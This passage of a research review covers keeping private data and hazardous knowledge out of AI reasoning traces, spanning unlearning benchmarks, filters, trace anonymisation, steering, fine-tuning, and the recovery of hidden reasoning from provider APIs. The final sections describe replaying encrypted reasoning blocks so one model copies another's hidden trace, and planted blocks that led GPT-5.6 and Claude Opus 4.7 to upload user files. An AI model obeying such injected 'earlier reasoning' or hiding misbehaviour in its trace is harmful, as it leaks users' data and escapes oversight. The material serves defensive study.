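Many methods date from before reasoning models, and the obvious way to adapt them is to apply $\ell_f$ to the answer and mask out the trace. In terms of the formula in the first section, this lowers the probability of the old answer given the prompt and the trace, $p(A \mid x, T)$, but doesn't penalize the probability of the old trace, $p(T \mid x)$. The trace may still change as a side effect, because both probabilities depend on the same weights. But training can meet the objective just by making the old answer less likely to follow the trace, while the model still states the fact in the trace.

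Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) built the *R-TOFU* benchmark to measure this. It extends TOFU, a set of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions each. To get realistic traces, they had GPT-4o rewrite each question to be about a real author, collected DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on it, and had GPT-4o write a similar trace for the fictitious author. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the full dataset and then tried to remove its knowledge of 1%, 5% or 10% of the fictitious authors.

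The next table shows the results for the 1% set. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the forgotten text. The other three methods train the model towards answering "I don't know".

| Method | Answer forgetting | Trace forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, answer only | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Gradient ascent, trace only | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
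| Gradient ascent, both | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| "I don't know" in the answer only | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| "I don't know" in both, without reasoning | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| "I don't know" after inconclusive reasoning | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Replacing only the answer gave the best answer score and the worst trace score. Training on the trace alone also improved the answer score, probably because the model could no longer reason its way to the fact, but that advantage disappeared with the larger forget sets. The last method, Yoon and colleagues' Reasoned IDK, teaches the model to reason plausibly about the question without reaching a conclusion. It had the best average on the 1% set but reduced utility somewhat, and on the 10% set its scores fell to 0.39 for answers and 0.18 for traces.

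Skipping the reasoning does not prevent these leaks. When Yoon and colleagues forced an empty or very short trace, some models that had seemed to forget gave the old answers again. After four rounds of training with one method, the model appeared to have forgotten everything when it reasoned normally, but it still scored high for recall when the trace was suppressed. Evidently, it could still answer the questions directly, without reasoning first.

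### Removing knowledge from the trace

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, studied hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test covering subjects such as dangerous biology. They started from an existing method, representation misdirection (RMU), which scrambles the model's internal activations when it processes text from the forget set. If $M_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, RMU pushes it towards a random vector $u$, scaled by a constant $c$:

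$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2.$$

RMU keeps the model's activations on the retain set close to those of the original model. It trains on written passages about the subject, so it never trains on the model's own reasoning about that subject.

Their own method, R²MU, adds two terms. For the first, they cut each forget-set passage into segments, had the model reason about each one, and applied the same scrambling to the resulting traces. The second keeps the model's activations on worked mathematics problems close to the original, to protect its ability to reason. The full objective is

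$$\ell_{\text{RMU}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{unthink}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{CoT}}.$$

OpenAI's o3-mini sorted the traces into four categories. A trace counted as leaking if it added relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right option. Reasoning skill is the average accuracy on two mathematics tests and one science test, and MMLU measures general knowledge.

| Model and method | Leaking traces | Correct WMDP answers | Reasoning skill | MMLU |
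|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before unlearning | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| 8B, RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| 8B, R²MU without the mathematics term | 1.0% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| 8B, R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| 14B, before unlearning | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| 14B, RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| 14B, R²MU without the mathematics term | 0.8% | 31.0% | 16.9% | 68.2% |
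| 14B, R²MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

RMU reduced answer accuracy to nearly the 25% expected from guessing, but hazardous knowledge still appeared in a fifth to a third of the traces. It also lowered the larger model's reasoning score by 17 points. R²MU nearly eliminated the leaks and kept most of the reasoning ability, though it kept that ability only because of the mathematics term. General knowledge declined about as much as under RMU. Two simpler fixes, forcing an empty trace and penalising words such as "wait" that prolong reasoning, barely helped.

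A weakness of the near-zero leak rates, however, is that irrelevant reasoning counted as success, so a trace of pure gibberish would have received a perfect score.

*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) applied R²MU to the fictitious authors in October 2026. On the 8-billion-parameter model, 95% to 100% of the non-leaking replies about the forgotten authors collapsed into repeated words or punctuation, often without reaching an answer. Utility fell from 0.787 before unlearning to between 0.549 and 0.585. Maccoby and Wang used the settings that had worked best on WMDP, so better tuning for this task might have reduced the damage. Their result is compatible with R²MU's good mathematics scores, because a model can reason normally about algebra and break down only on the forgotten subjects.

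Maccoby and Wang's alternative, REDaCT, leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model is running. A small classifier reads the finished trace sentence by sentence. At the first sentence that reveals a forgotten fact, the system cuts the trace, appends a short sequence of learned vectors (the corrective embedding), and lets the model continue from there. It repeats this up to three times if necessary, then checks the answer. Maccoby and Wang trained the vectors by minimising

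$$R + \max(0,\, a - F) + \max(0,\, K - b).$$

Here $R$, $F$ and $K$ are the model's losses on a refusal, the leaking text, and ordinary reasoning about other authors. A low loss means that the model is likely to produce that continuation, so the first term favours a refusal. The second term makes the leaking text less likely until $F$ reaches the margin $a$. The third applies only when $K$ exceeds the margin $b$, and keeps ordinary reasoning from becoming too unlikely.

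On the same 8-billion-parameter model, REDaCT removed the forgotten facts from every answer, and its trace scores ranged from 0.977 to 1.000. It produced a coherent refusal every time, and utility stayed within 0.016 of the original. Response time rose by 5.9% on questions about forgotten authors and by 0.8% on the others. REDaCT also worked on most indirect questions, although the trace score on the smallest forget set fell to 0.921.

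Maccoby and Wang acknowledge that the knowledge is still in the weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the classifier, so REDaCT suits a hosted service better than an open-weight release. The operator must also hold back the trace until the classifier has checked it, or a user watching the text appear would see the leak before the correction. The classifier was trained on questions about the same authors it had to protect, so each new deletion request would need new training data.

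Maccoby and Wang also found that two of the three parts of R-TOFU's trace score reward any text that differs from the original trace. On the 10% forget set, R²MU's gibberish scored higher than REDaCT's coherent refusal on those two parts for 96.2% of the prompts, although neither contained a forgotten fact. High trace scores in R-TOFU are therefore hard to interpret. The very low scores for answer-only training are more trustworthy, since a trace has to resemble the original closely to get one. The evidence on unlearning is also narrow. *STaR* (2026), a later method, uses the same benchmark and the same 8-billion-parameter model, and all the models in these experiments are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with at most 14 billion parameters.

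### Does a leaking trace mean the weights remember?

*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tests whether a leak in the trace but not in the answer shows that the weights still hold the knowledge, and whether the gap between the two leak rates measures how much knowledge remains. A canary is an unusual phrase that researchers plant in the training data so that they can search for it later.

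Researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on data about 60 fictional authors, each with one canary phrase, using traces that restated the author's biography. They then applied an unlearning method to the answers only. To test the model, they prompted it with the first six words of a canary, and a program checked whether the full phrase appeared in the trace and in the answer. After unlearning, the full phrase appeared in 83% of traces and 60% of answers.

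Next they kept the weights fixed and replaced the model's trace with a short neutral sentence. The phrase then appeared in only 37% of answers, a drop as large as the gap. When they repeated the experiment with a different random seed, the same replacement raised the rate from 68% to 100%. So even with identical weights, the answer rate, and therefore the gap, depends heavily on what the trace contains.

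The format of the output caused further problems. At least 60% of a Llama-based model's replies lacked the marker that closes the trace, so the program counted each of those replies entirely as an answer and reported a gap of minus 92 points. Counting them entirely as traces would have given plus 92. In 12 of the Qwen model's 14 replies with the canary only in the trace, the answer repeated the opening words from the prompt and stopped. Unlearning had trained the model to cut its answers short, but the trace still contained a biography that the training had not affected.

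This is a strong objection to using the gap as a measure of memory, but the evidence of leakage still holds. A reader of those traces would have seen the canary 83% of the time, whatever the explanation. The audit also reproduces the finding that answer-only training does not remove leaks from the trace. Wang, Fan and colleagues' leak rates for RMU are still valid measurements of what the traces contained. The repeated-biography problem is less likely there because the model had not learned the WMDP material from traces written for the test.

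Li, Fan and Zhuang caution that their result doesn't rule out hidden memory either. Tests that recover the answer itself, such as Yoon and colleagues' experiments with suppressed traces, give better evidence of hidden memory. The audit's second run is also evidence of it, since a model that completes every canary after a change of trace has not forgotten them. A clean trace and answer may be enough for a provider that only needs to keep a fact from its users. But a provider that claims to have deleted someone's data from the model needs evidence about the weights, which neither a clean trace nor a small gap provides.

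## Methods for keeping sensitive data out of the trace

Unlearning removes knowledge that a model should not have, but a model usually has to read the personal data in a prompt to help the user. Several methods allow this while trying to keep the data out of the reasoning trace.

These methods protect different people. An operator can wait until the model has finished its answer and then delete personal data from the stored trace. That protects the data from anyone who reads the log later, and it cannot affect the answer. The operator can also clean the trace before the model answers. If $r(T)$ is the cleaned version of the trace $T$, the answer $A$ to a prompt $x$ then comes from

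$$p(A \mid x, r(T))$$

instead of $p(A \mid x, T)$, so the cleaning can change what the model tells the user or does with a tool. Steering and training act earlier still. They change $p(T \mid x)$, so that the model is less likely to write the data down at all.

### Instructions

Telling a model to keep personal data out of its reasoning mostly fails, because models are bad at following any instruction about their reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open-weight models, including gpt-oss, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, with instructions about the language, format and length of the trace. Even the best model complied in fewer than 25% of its traces, and compliance was lower on harder problems. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released in 2025) complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as not to use the word "chromosome" while reasoning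 about a genetics problem.

An extra difficulty with privacy instructions is that a model has to identify the data to leave it out, and a reasoning model tends to identify it in writing. In an example from Das and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b had to announce an employee's promotion without the person's name, staff number or e-mail address. The announcement contained none of them, but the model listed all three in its trace while planning what to remove.

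### Filtering the finished text

Ahrend and colleagues compared four kinds of filter on the output of six models from 2024 and 2025:

- A rule-based filter looks for patterns, such as the "@" in an e-mail address or the 12 to 19 digits of a card number.
- A word-frequency classifier estimates from the words in a text whether it contains personal data. Its 2,220 training examples included texts with personal data and the same kind of text with the data removed.
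- An entity recogniser, GLiNER2, finds spans of text that match labels such as "person" or "full name". It has only 205 million parameters.
- A language model acts as a judge and decides whether the output leaks. Ahrend and colleagues tried OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Opus in this role.

They scored the filters with an F1 score for each type of data, which penalises both missed leaks and false alarms, and then weighted the types by risk:

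$$F1_{\text{risk}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, F1_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The weight $w_k$ is 1 for names, sex, job titles and employers. It is 3 for dates of birth, phone numbers, e-mail addresses and two kinds of network address, and 9 for credit card and social security numbers. The weights of the 11 types add up to 4 × 1 + 5 × 3 + 2 × 9 = 37, so the two most sensitive types make up almost half of the score. Macro-F1 is the same average with equal weights. The last column shows the share of output tokens that were still sensitive after filtering.

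| Filter | Recall | Macro-F1 | Risk-weighted F1 | Sensitive tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.414 | 0.472 | 0.632 | 2.48% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.321 | 0.387 | 0.310 | 1.17% |
| GLiNER2 | 0.560 | 0.544 | 0.841 | 0.10% |
| o4-mini as judge | 0.492 | 0.597 | 0.682 | 2.01% |
| Claude Opus as judge | 0.848 | 0.854 | 0.741 | 0.23% |

Claude Opus found the most leaks, but it missed some of the most sensitive numbers, which GLiNER2 caught more reliably. The confidence intervals for their risk-weighted scores overlap widely (0.740 to 0.937 for GLiNER2 and 0.551 to 0.924 for Claude Opus), so it is uncertain which ranks higher. The choice of weights makes a simple filter look much better than it does under macro-F1. The rules have patterns for only seven of the 11 types and cannot recognise names or employers. If they scored 1 on those seven types and 0 on the rest, their macro-F1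 would be 0.64 (7/11), but their risk-weighted F1 would be 0.89 (33/37).

No filter was best for every model. Claude Opus scored 0.998 on the output of Llama 3.3 and 0.995 on Mixtral's, but only 0.256 on DeepSeek-R1's, where the rules did best with 0.637. GLiNER2 was best on the output of o3 and Claude Opus, and its lowest score on any model was 0.619. Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning embeds the data in altered forms that filters don't detect. This explanation fits poorly with their method, which counts only data that reappears word for word, so missing a paraphrase would not count as missing a leak. A long trace that refers to a card number without stating it might instead cause false alarms. Either way, an operator who changes models has to test the filter again.

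GLiNER2 looks like the safest default for an operator who can't do that. It is also small enough to run on the operator's own hardware, whereas a hosted judge receives the data it is supposed to protect. Judges can also leak. During development, the judge tended to repeat its instructions and write long replies until Ahrend and colleagues restricted it to a fixed output format.

All these filters look for recognisable data, but a reply can disclose information without containing any. Otroshi Shahreza asked models yes-or-no questions about another person's record, such as whether the person had a particular diagnosis. With reasoning off, Apertus 8B answered 93% of the diagnosis questions correctly, and a filter would find nothing to remove from the word "yes". With reasoning on, 36% to 87% of the replies to such questions, depending on the model, had the protected record in the trace but not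 in the one-word answer. Even if a filter removed the record from all of those traces, the answers could still disclose the information. Most of the models also reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a filter that searches for the original text would miss the translations.

### Replacing the data before the answer

Green and colleagues proposed RANA, short for "reason, anonymise, answer". The model reasons as usual until it writes the marker that ends the trace. The system then pauses generation, uses GPT-4o-mini to find personal data in the trace, and replaces each item with a placeholder such as "&lt;name&gt;". The model writes its answer from the edited trace. This method requires control over generation, which most customers of hosted models don't have.

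Green and colleagues tested RANA on eight reasoning models from 2025, using the synthetic user profiles described earlier. Utility, the share of appropriate requests for data that the model fulfilled, fell by 8.13 percentage points on average. Five models lost 10 to 15 points, QwQ-32B and s1.1 lost two or three, and DeepSeek-R1 gained five. Privacy, the share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure, rose by 3.13 points on average, and s1.1 gained the most, from 68% to 78%.

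These privacy figures describe the answers. The traces become clean by construction, except for anything the detector misses. RANA has only an indirect effect on the answers, because the original data is still in the prompt. A model that takes the user's age from its trace will find a placeholder there and may become more cautious about sharing anything. A model that takes the age from the prompt can carry on as before, and for such a model

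$$p(A \mid x, r(T)) \approx p(A \mid x, T).$$

That explains why RANA left answer privacy unchanged for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that relied least on their traces in the earlier test with altered phone numbers. It doesn't explain the result for s1, whose answer privacy also stayed the same while its utility fell by 10 points.

RANA is still useful for models that do not use the private data in their traces. It keeps this data out of the operator's logs with little or no loss of utility. It also removes private data that can leak into the answer when a model resumes its reasoning there, or when a prompt injection makes it repeat the trace. It does not protect against an injection that extracts the prompt itself.

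Das and colleagues object that RANA moves the risk to the redaction model and to the transfer between the two models. This is fair if traces are sent to an outside service, but using a detector on the operator's own machines would largely address the problem.

### When the reasoning needs the data

Most of these methods assume that a model can reason just as well without the personal data in its trace. RANA's loss of utility could mean that this assumption is false, or only that GPT-4o-mini replaced the wrong text. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) ruled out the second explanation by giving RANA a perfect detector, a program that replaced exactly the passages already marked as private in the benchmarks. The paper tested six models from the Qwen 3 and Phi 4 families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks were PasswordEval, the test with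 secrets and passwords described earlier, and PEEP, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots.

Utility fell in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and test, which Puerto and colleagues take as evidence of an inherent trade-off between privacy and utility. The sizes of the changes suggest that the trade-off is largely limited to PasswordEval, where five models became 5 to 11 percentage points less likely to give the secret to an authorised user and the sixth did not change. On PEEP, answer quality moved by less than 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, in either direction.

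The data matters much more in PasswordEval than in PEEP, where many requests probably need no private detail. In PasswordEval, the model has to compare two passwords and then pass on a secret, and it can do neither from a trace where placeholders replace them. Anonymising the trace thus seems to barely affect task performance when the personal data is incidental, but to reduce it substantially when the task depends on that data.

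Calculations are likely to be the hardest case. To answer Otroshi Shahreza's questions about age differences, models looked up the birth dates in the trace and calculated from them. Those requests were attacks, but a doctor's AI assistant that checks a dose against a patient's age does the same kind of work. Replacing the age with a placeholder before the model does the calculation would remove information it needs. RANA avoids this problem by inserting placeholders only after the reasoning is over, but a model that has learned never to write down personal data cannot avoid it.

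### Steering the model's activations

Steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, applied it to leaking traces from the same kind of user profiles. They used 15% of the benchmark to build a steering vector. For each prompt they recorded the activation $H$ at the last token, sorted the recordings by whether the resulting trace had leaked, and took the difference between the two averages:

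$$\Delta S = \mu^{\text{leak}} - \mu^{\text{non}}, \qquad \hat{S} = \frac{\Delta S}{\lVert \Delta S \rVert}.$$

When the model reads a new prompt, SALT adds a multiple of this vector to the activation in the final layer:

$$H' = H + \lambda \hat{S}.$$

A negative $\lambda$ pushes the model away from leaking, since $\hat{S}$ points towards it. Batra and colleagues chose the strength on another 15% of the benchmark and tested the method on the remaining 2,912 prompts.

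The share of traces with an inappropriate disclosure fell from 72.7% to 59.5% for QwQ-32B, from 38.5% to 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 7.7% to 5.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Batra and colleagues report these changes as reductions of 18.2%, 17.9% and 31.2% relative to each model's starting rate. The largest relative reduction was in the smallest model, which scored only 0.106 out of 1 for utility and so was barely doing the task. QwQ-32B's utility rose from 0.812 to 0.843. Llama's fell from 0.758 to 0.710, a relative loss of 6.3%, although Batra and colleagues give the losses as below 5% in their summary.

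SALT needs little compute and its strength is easy to adjust, but QwQ-32B still leaked in about six traces out of ten. One reason may be where SALT intervenes. In a standard transformer, the final layer's output at a given token is used only to predict the next token. If SALT edits that output, it can directly affect only the first token of the trace, and it can improve the rest only through that token. Batra and colleagues found the largest differences between leaking and non-leaking prompts a few layers earlier, around layers 49 to 51 in QwQ-32B, so steering there might work better. They built and tested the vector on the same benchmark, so it is unclear whether it would work on other kinds of private data.

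### Training models to reason privately

Das and colleagues made 350 medical and financial questions with traces that avoid personal data. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on these examples, adjusting about 0.1% to 1% of each model's parameters. They compared this with giving models without this fine-tuning a long prompt that told them to replace all personal data with placeholders before reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored the privacy of each trace from 0 to 100, and they also calculated the share of trace tokens that contained personal data from the prompt.

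| Model | Privacy score: original / fine-tuned / prompted | Personal data in trace: original / fine-tuned / prompted |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.1 / 96.9 / 98.6 | 5.0% / 0.1% / 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 60.2 / 82.5 / 80.2 | 6.8% / 1.5% / 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5 / 91.7 / 79.9 | 3.0% / 0.8% / 1.3% |
| Phi-4 | 84.6 / 90.4 / 99.0 | 12.1% / 1.3% / 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 77.6 / 81.7 / 97.1 | 8.2% / not usable / 4.1% |

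The figure for QwQ-32B is omitted because the paper reports a fall larger than the original rate, which must be an error. No model lost more than 3.3 points of utility out of 100.

Das and colleagues conclude from the judge's scores that strong models need only a good prompt, but the token counts do not support this. Fine-tuning gave a lower share of personal data in the trace than prompting did in all four models with usable figures, and prompting slightly raised the share in two. Neither measure is fully reliable, since the judge may be wrong and the share can rise simply because the trace gets shorter. The fine-tuned models also received a short privacy instruction that the original models did not, so training may not explain all of the improvement.

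In one training example, the question is about a patient's age. The reasoning needs the age, so the trace states it and leaves out the rest of the record. The age doesn't count as personal data in that example. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which details are exempt.

Puerto and colleagues trained models without any private data. They reasoned that if traces leak because models fail to follow instructions while reasoning, then training them to follow instructions better in general should reduce the leaks. They took DeepSeek-R1's solutions to simple mathematics problems and had another model rewrite the traces to follow an arbitrary instruction, such as reasoning in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein. They then fine-tuned the six Qwen 3 and Phi 4 models on 1,000 to 3,000 of these examples, using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that an operator can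 load and unload.

The adapter that worked best for the trace raised Qwen 3 8B's compliance with instructions in the trace from 39% to 76% on a standard test, but cut compliance in the answer from 87% to 47%. Puerto and colleagues therefore used two adapters, a method they call Staged Decoding. The system uses the first adapter to write the trace, then switches to the second at the marker that ends the trace. This brought compliance in the answer back to 86%.

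On PasswordEval, the models also received a privacy instruction and one worked example. The next table compares the original models with Staged Decoding. Trace privacy is 100% minus the leak rate, and utility is the share of authorised users who got the secret.

| Model | Trace privacy (%) | PasswordEval utility (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26.1 → 22.3 | 56.0 → 57.0 | 28.3 → 14.8 |
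| Qwen 3 4B | 14.1 → 45.3 | 78.4 → 61.6 | 40.8 → 21.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 13.3 → 79.0 | 80.1 → 80.6 | 41.0 → 22.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8 → 90.0 | 73.3 → 83.1 | 45.0 → 28.0 |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 11.7 → 54.4 | 64.4 → 59.8 | 34.9 → 19.6 |
| Phi 4 14B | 74.6 → 92.3 | 48.7 → 49.9 | 40.7 → 25.8 |

These are the largest improvements in trace privacy among the methods that don't replace the text afterwards, and they came from training data that never mentions privacy. This is good evidence that many of the leaks occur because models don't follow instructions in the trace. The smallest model did not benefit, perhaps because it performed poorly when the adapter changed.

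However, the combined privacy scores obscure a decline in answer privacy. On PEEP, trace privacy rose in all six models, but five of them leaked more in their answers than before. Phi 4 14B's trace privacy rose from 0.4% to 71.6%, while its answer privacy fell from 96.6% to 81.9%. That could be a bad trade for a service that hides its traces and shows its answers.

All six models also lost 14 to 19 points of accuracy in mathematics. Puerto and colleagues attribute this partly to their small training set and partly to a general conflict between reasoning well and following instructions. The test may also contribute, because its problems include instructions about the form of the response, and a model that follows them in its trace has less freedom to reason. Since the adapters are separate from the model, an operator could load them only for requests that contain personal data and use the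 original model for mathematics. A model trained to control its trace could also use that ability to hide misbehaviour.

Training can also improve the answers without cleaning the traces. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method that rewards models for reasoning explicitly about whether a disclosure is appropriate. With about 700 synthetic examples, it reduced leakage by up to 40% on the human-annotated PrivacyLens benchmark. But as Puerto and colleagues point out, a model trained this way still repeats the private data in its trace while it decides what to share. An operator using such a model would still need to filter the logs.

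## Recovering reasoning that a provider has hidden

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google protect their models' reasoning traces mainly by withholding them, which works only as long as nobody can recover the text. Trace extraction is the recovery of reasoning that a provider has hidden. It can produce three quite different things:

- the real trace, meaning the text that the model wrote before its answer
- a visible imitation, which the model writes into its answer because the attacker has induced it to reason there
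- a reconstruction, which another model writes from the question, the answer and sometimes the provider's summary

Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, show why an imitation of hidden reasoning is hard to judge. They compare the hidden trace under an ordinary prompt ($r_0$), the hidden trace under the attacker's prompt ($r_1$) and the visible reasoning ($r_2$). If $r_2$ matches $r_1$ but not $r_0$, the attacker has an accurate copy of reasoning that the attack changed. With a closed model, the attacker sees only $r_2$ and cannot check whether it matches either hidden trace.

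Whether an attacker needs the real trace depends on their goal. An attacker looking for a random password that appears only in the trace needs the original, because no one can reconstruct the password from an answer that omits it. An imitation or reconstruction may be good enough for training a competing model.

### Distillation and the campaigns of 2026

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors who distill a company's models without its permission.

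Traces make good training data because they show a student model every step towards an answer. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are public. Before this training, it solved 28.3% of JEEBench, a set of mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Training on R1's answers alone lowered this to 21.6%, while training on both answers and traces raised it to 43.7%.

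Anthropic has published the most figures on unauthorised distillation. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In a later letter to two US senators, it accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. By September, it had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a news summary, describes one Alibaba operation of 151 million exchanges aimed at the chain-of-thought reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. That total may include the exchanges in the letter.

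The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations on 8 September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists extracting chain-of-thought reasoning among the companies' advanced tactics. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

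The evidence for that last claim is weaker than the evidence that the campaigns took place. The number of exchanges shows how much a company requested, but it is a poor guide to how much its models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models after that period, so they could only have contributed to later versions.

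### Why customers hold the encrypted trace

A model that works on a task over many requests needs its earlier reasoning, but the provider's servers often keep no record of the conversation between requests. Providers do this partly to save money. They also do it because business customers often demand zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not store their prompts or the model's replies (TechTalks, *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces of frontier AI*, 2026).

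The provider therefore leaves the encrypted copy of the trace, called an encrypted reasoning block, with the customer's software until the next request. Some websites use cookies in the same way, storing a visitor's session data in the visitor's browser in a form only the site can read.

The providers have not published their designs, but the blocks behave like the output of authenticated encryption with associated data, a standard technique. In general terms, the server takes the trace $T$, a secret key $k$, a nonce $n$ (a number that it uses only once) and some associated data $d$, such as the model's name, and computes

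$$(C, g) = \mathrm{Enc}_k(n, T, d).$$

$C$ is the encrypted reasoning trace and $g$ is an authentication tag. The customer cannot read the trace without $k$. If anyone changes $C$, $n$ or $d$, the tag no longer matches and the server rejects the block.

But a block that someone copies without changing still has a valid tag, because authenticated encryption only proves that the provider made the block. To check who is sending it and in which conversation, the provider can include the user and the session in $d$ and compare them with the request, but the major providers evidently did not do this in the first half of 2026.

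### How the blocks became readable

Matthew Green, a cryptographer (not the Green of *Leaky Thoughts*), described the weakness in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, 29 May 2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers rejected altered blocks of encrypted reasoning but accepted unaltered ones out of order, in other sessions and from other accounts. OpenAI's also accepted them across models. This was probably because each company encrypted all users' reasoning with a single global key.

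The server's acceptance of the block did not prove that the model read it, but one test suggested that it did. The model reasoned about a social security number in one session, and the number then appeared unprompted in a new session that ran under a different account and had received only the block. Matthew Green made little further progress. When the model was told in the first session to keep something secret, it mostly kept it secret in the second session too.

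Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues got past this obstacle in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026), which tested whether blocks could be moved between models, sessions and users. The results are for models that were current in early July 2026. Every Gemini model tested could read the blocks of every other, and the GPT-5.6 models could read those of all earlier GPT generations. The Claude models could read one another's blocks, except those of Claude Fable 5, which only that model could read. It was therefore evidently practical to restrict blocks to the model that produced them.

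This compatibility lets a developer start a task on an expensive model and finish it on a cheap one. It also meant that the strongest model's traces were only as secure as the weakest model. A model such as Claude Opus 4.8 is extensively trained to refuse requests for its hidden reasoning, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, would copy out a trace from Opus as if it were its own. The attacker never had to break the encryption, because the provider's server decrypted the block for the model.

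A model that claims to copy a hidden text may be making it up. Matthew Green had found that models asked for their system prompts produced convincing ones, even though they had none in the setting he tested. Panfilov and colleagues therefore compared the length of each recovered trace with the reasoning token count the provider had reported. On 120 programming problems, the two numbers were close for most traces. A matching length doesn't prove that every word is right, but the recovered texts also contained names, keys and addresses that the copying model could have obtained only from the block.

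The flaw had four consequences.

It gave competitors real traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models for distillation. At Haiku's prices, copying 10,000 long traces would have cost about $720. An attacker who took the blocks from published logs would not have had to pay for the original reasoning. The provider would also have seen no suspicious requests to its strongest model.

Recovering the hidden reasoning exposed hazardous content. In one demonstration, Opus 4.8 answered a question about car theft with harmless advice for manufacturers, while its trace described the thieves' methods. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a current closed model can also produce material in its trace that it leaves out of its answer.

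It let strangers read personal data and passwords in session logs that other people had published.

Finally, it allowed a prompt injection that left no trace in a session's visible text. People sometimes continue a long agent session that someone else has shared, and their software sends the stored blocks back to the provider. In one test, a block contained o4-mini's reasoning about backing up files to an outside server. GPT-5.6 Sol received it along with a request for a script to edit a slide presentation, and wrote a script that also uploaded the presentation. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 continued a research session containing a planted block and uploaded its notes after every change. These are two successful demonstrations, without a success rate. They are a special case of thought injection, in which a model treats outside text as its own earlier reasoning.

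The providers have since closed the flaw. When Matthew Green reported the replays in the spring, OpenAI said it could not reproduce them, and Anthropic saw no security implications but considered adding a warning for developers. After Panfilov and colleagues reported working attacks, all the providers acknowledged the report, and by August the attacks no longer worked.

The recovered traces also allowed a test for distillation. Panfilov and colleagues gave Moonshot's Kimi-K3 the first 1% of Opus 4.8's trace on each of 30 exam questions and let it continue. On 29 of the 30, its visible answer shared more words and phrases with Opus's answer than it did without that opening. The overlap on science and mathematics questions rose from 0.16 to 0.31. Another model, Inkling, showed no significant change, and neither did Kimi-K3 when its opening came from Inkling. This pattern fits the US agencies'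 statement that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on Claude outputs, but the researchers say it can't establish distillation. Kimi-K3 could have absorbed the style from Claude-written text on the web, for example.

### What public logs contained

Developers often publish logs of their agents' work so that others can reproduce it. Panfilov and colleagues collected logs of 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered the text of 315,320 reasoning blocks. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged possible leaks, and a second automated judge separated real sensitive items from harmless strings such as placeholders.

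Of the blocks, 1,028 (0.3%) contained at least one real item, and so did 328 of the sessions (4.9%). Both counts use the second judge's verdicts and both include sessions from benchmarks, so we can compare them. A session had 47 blocks on average. If leaks fell independently on blocks, the share of affected sessions would be about

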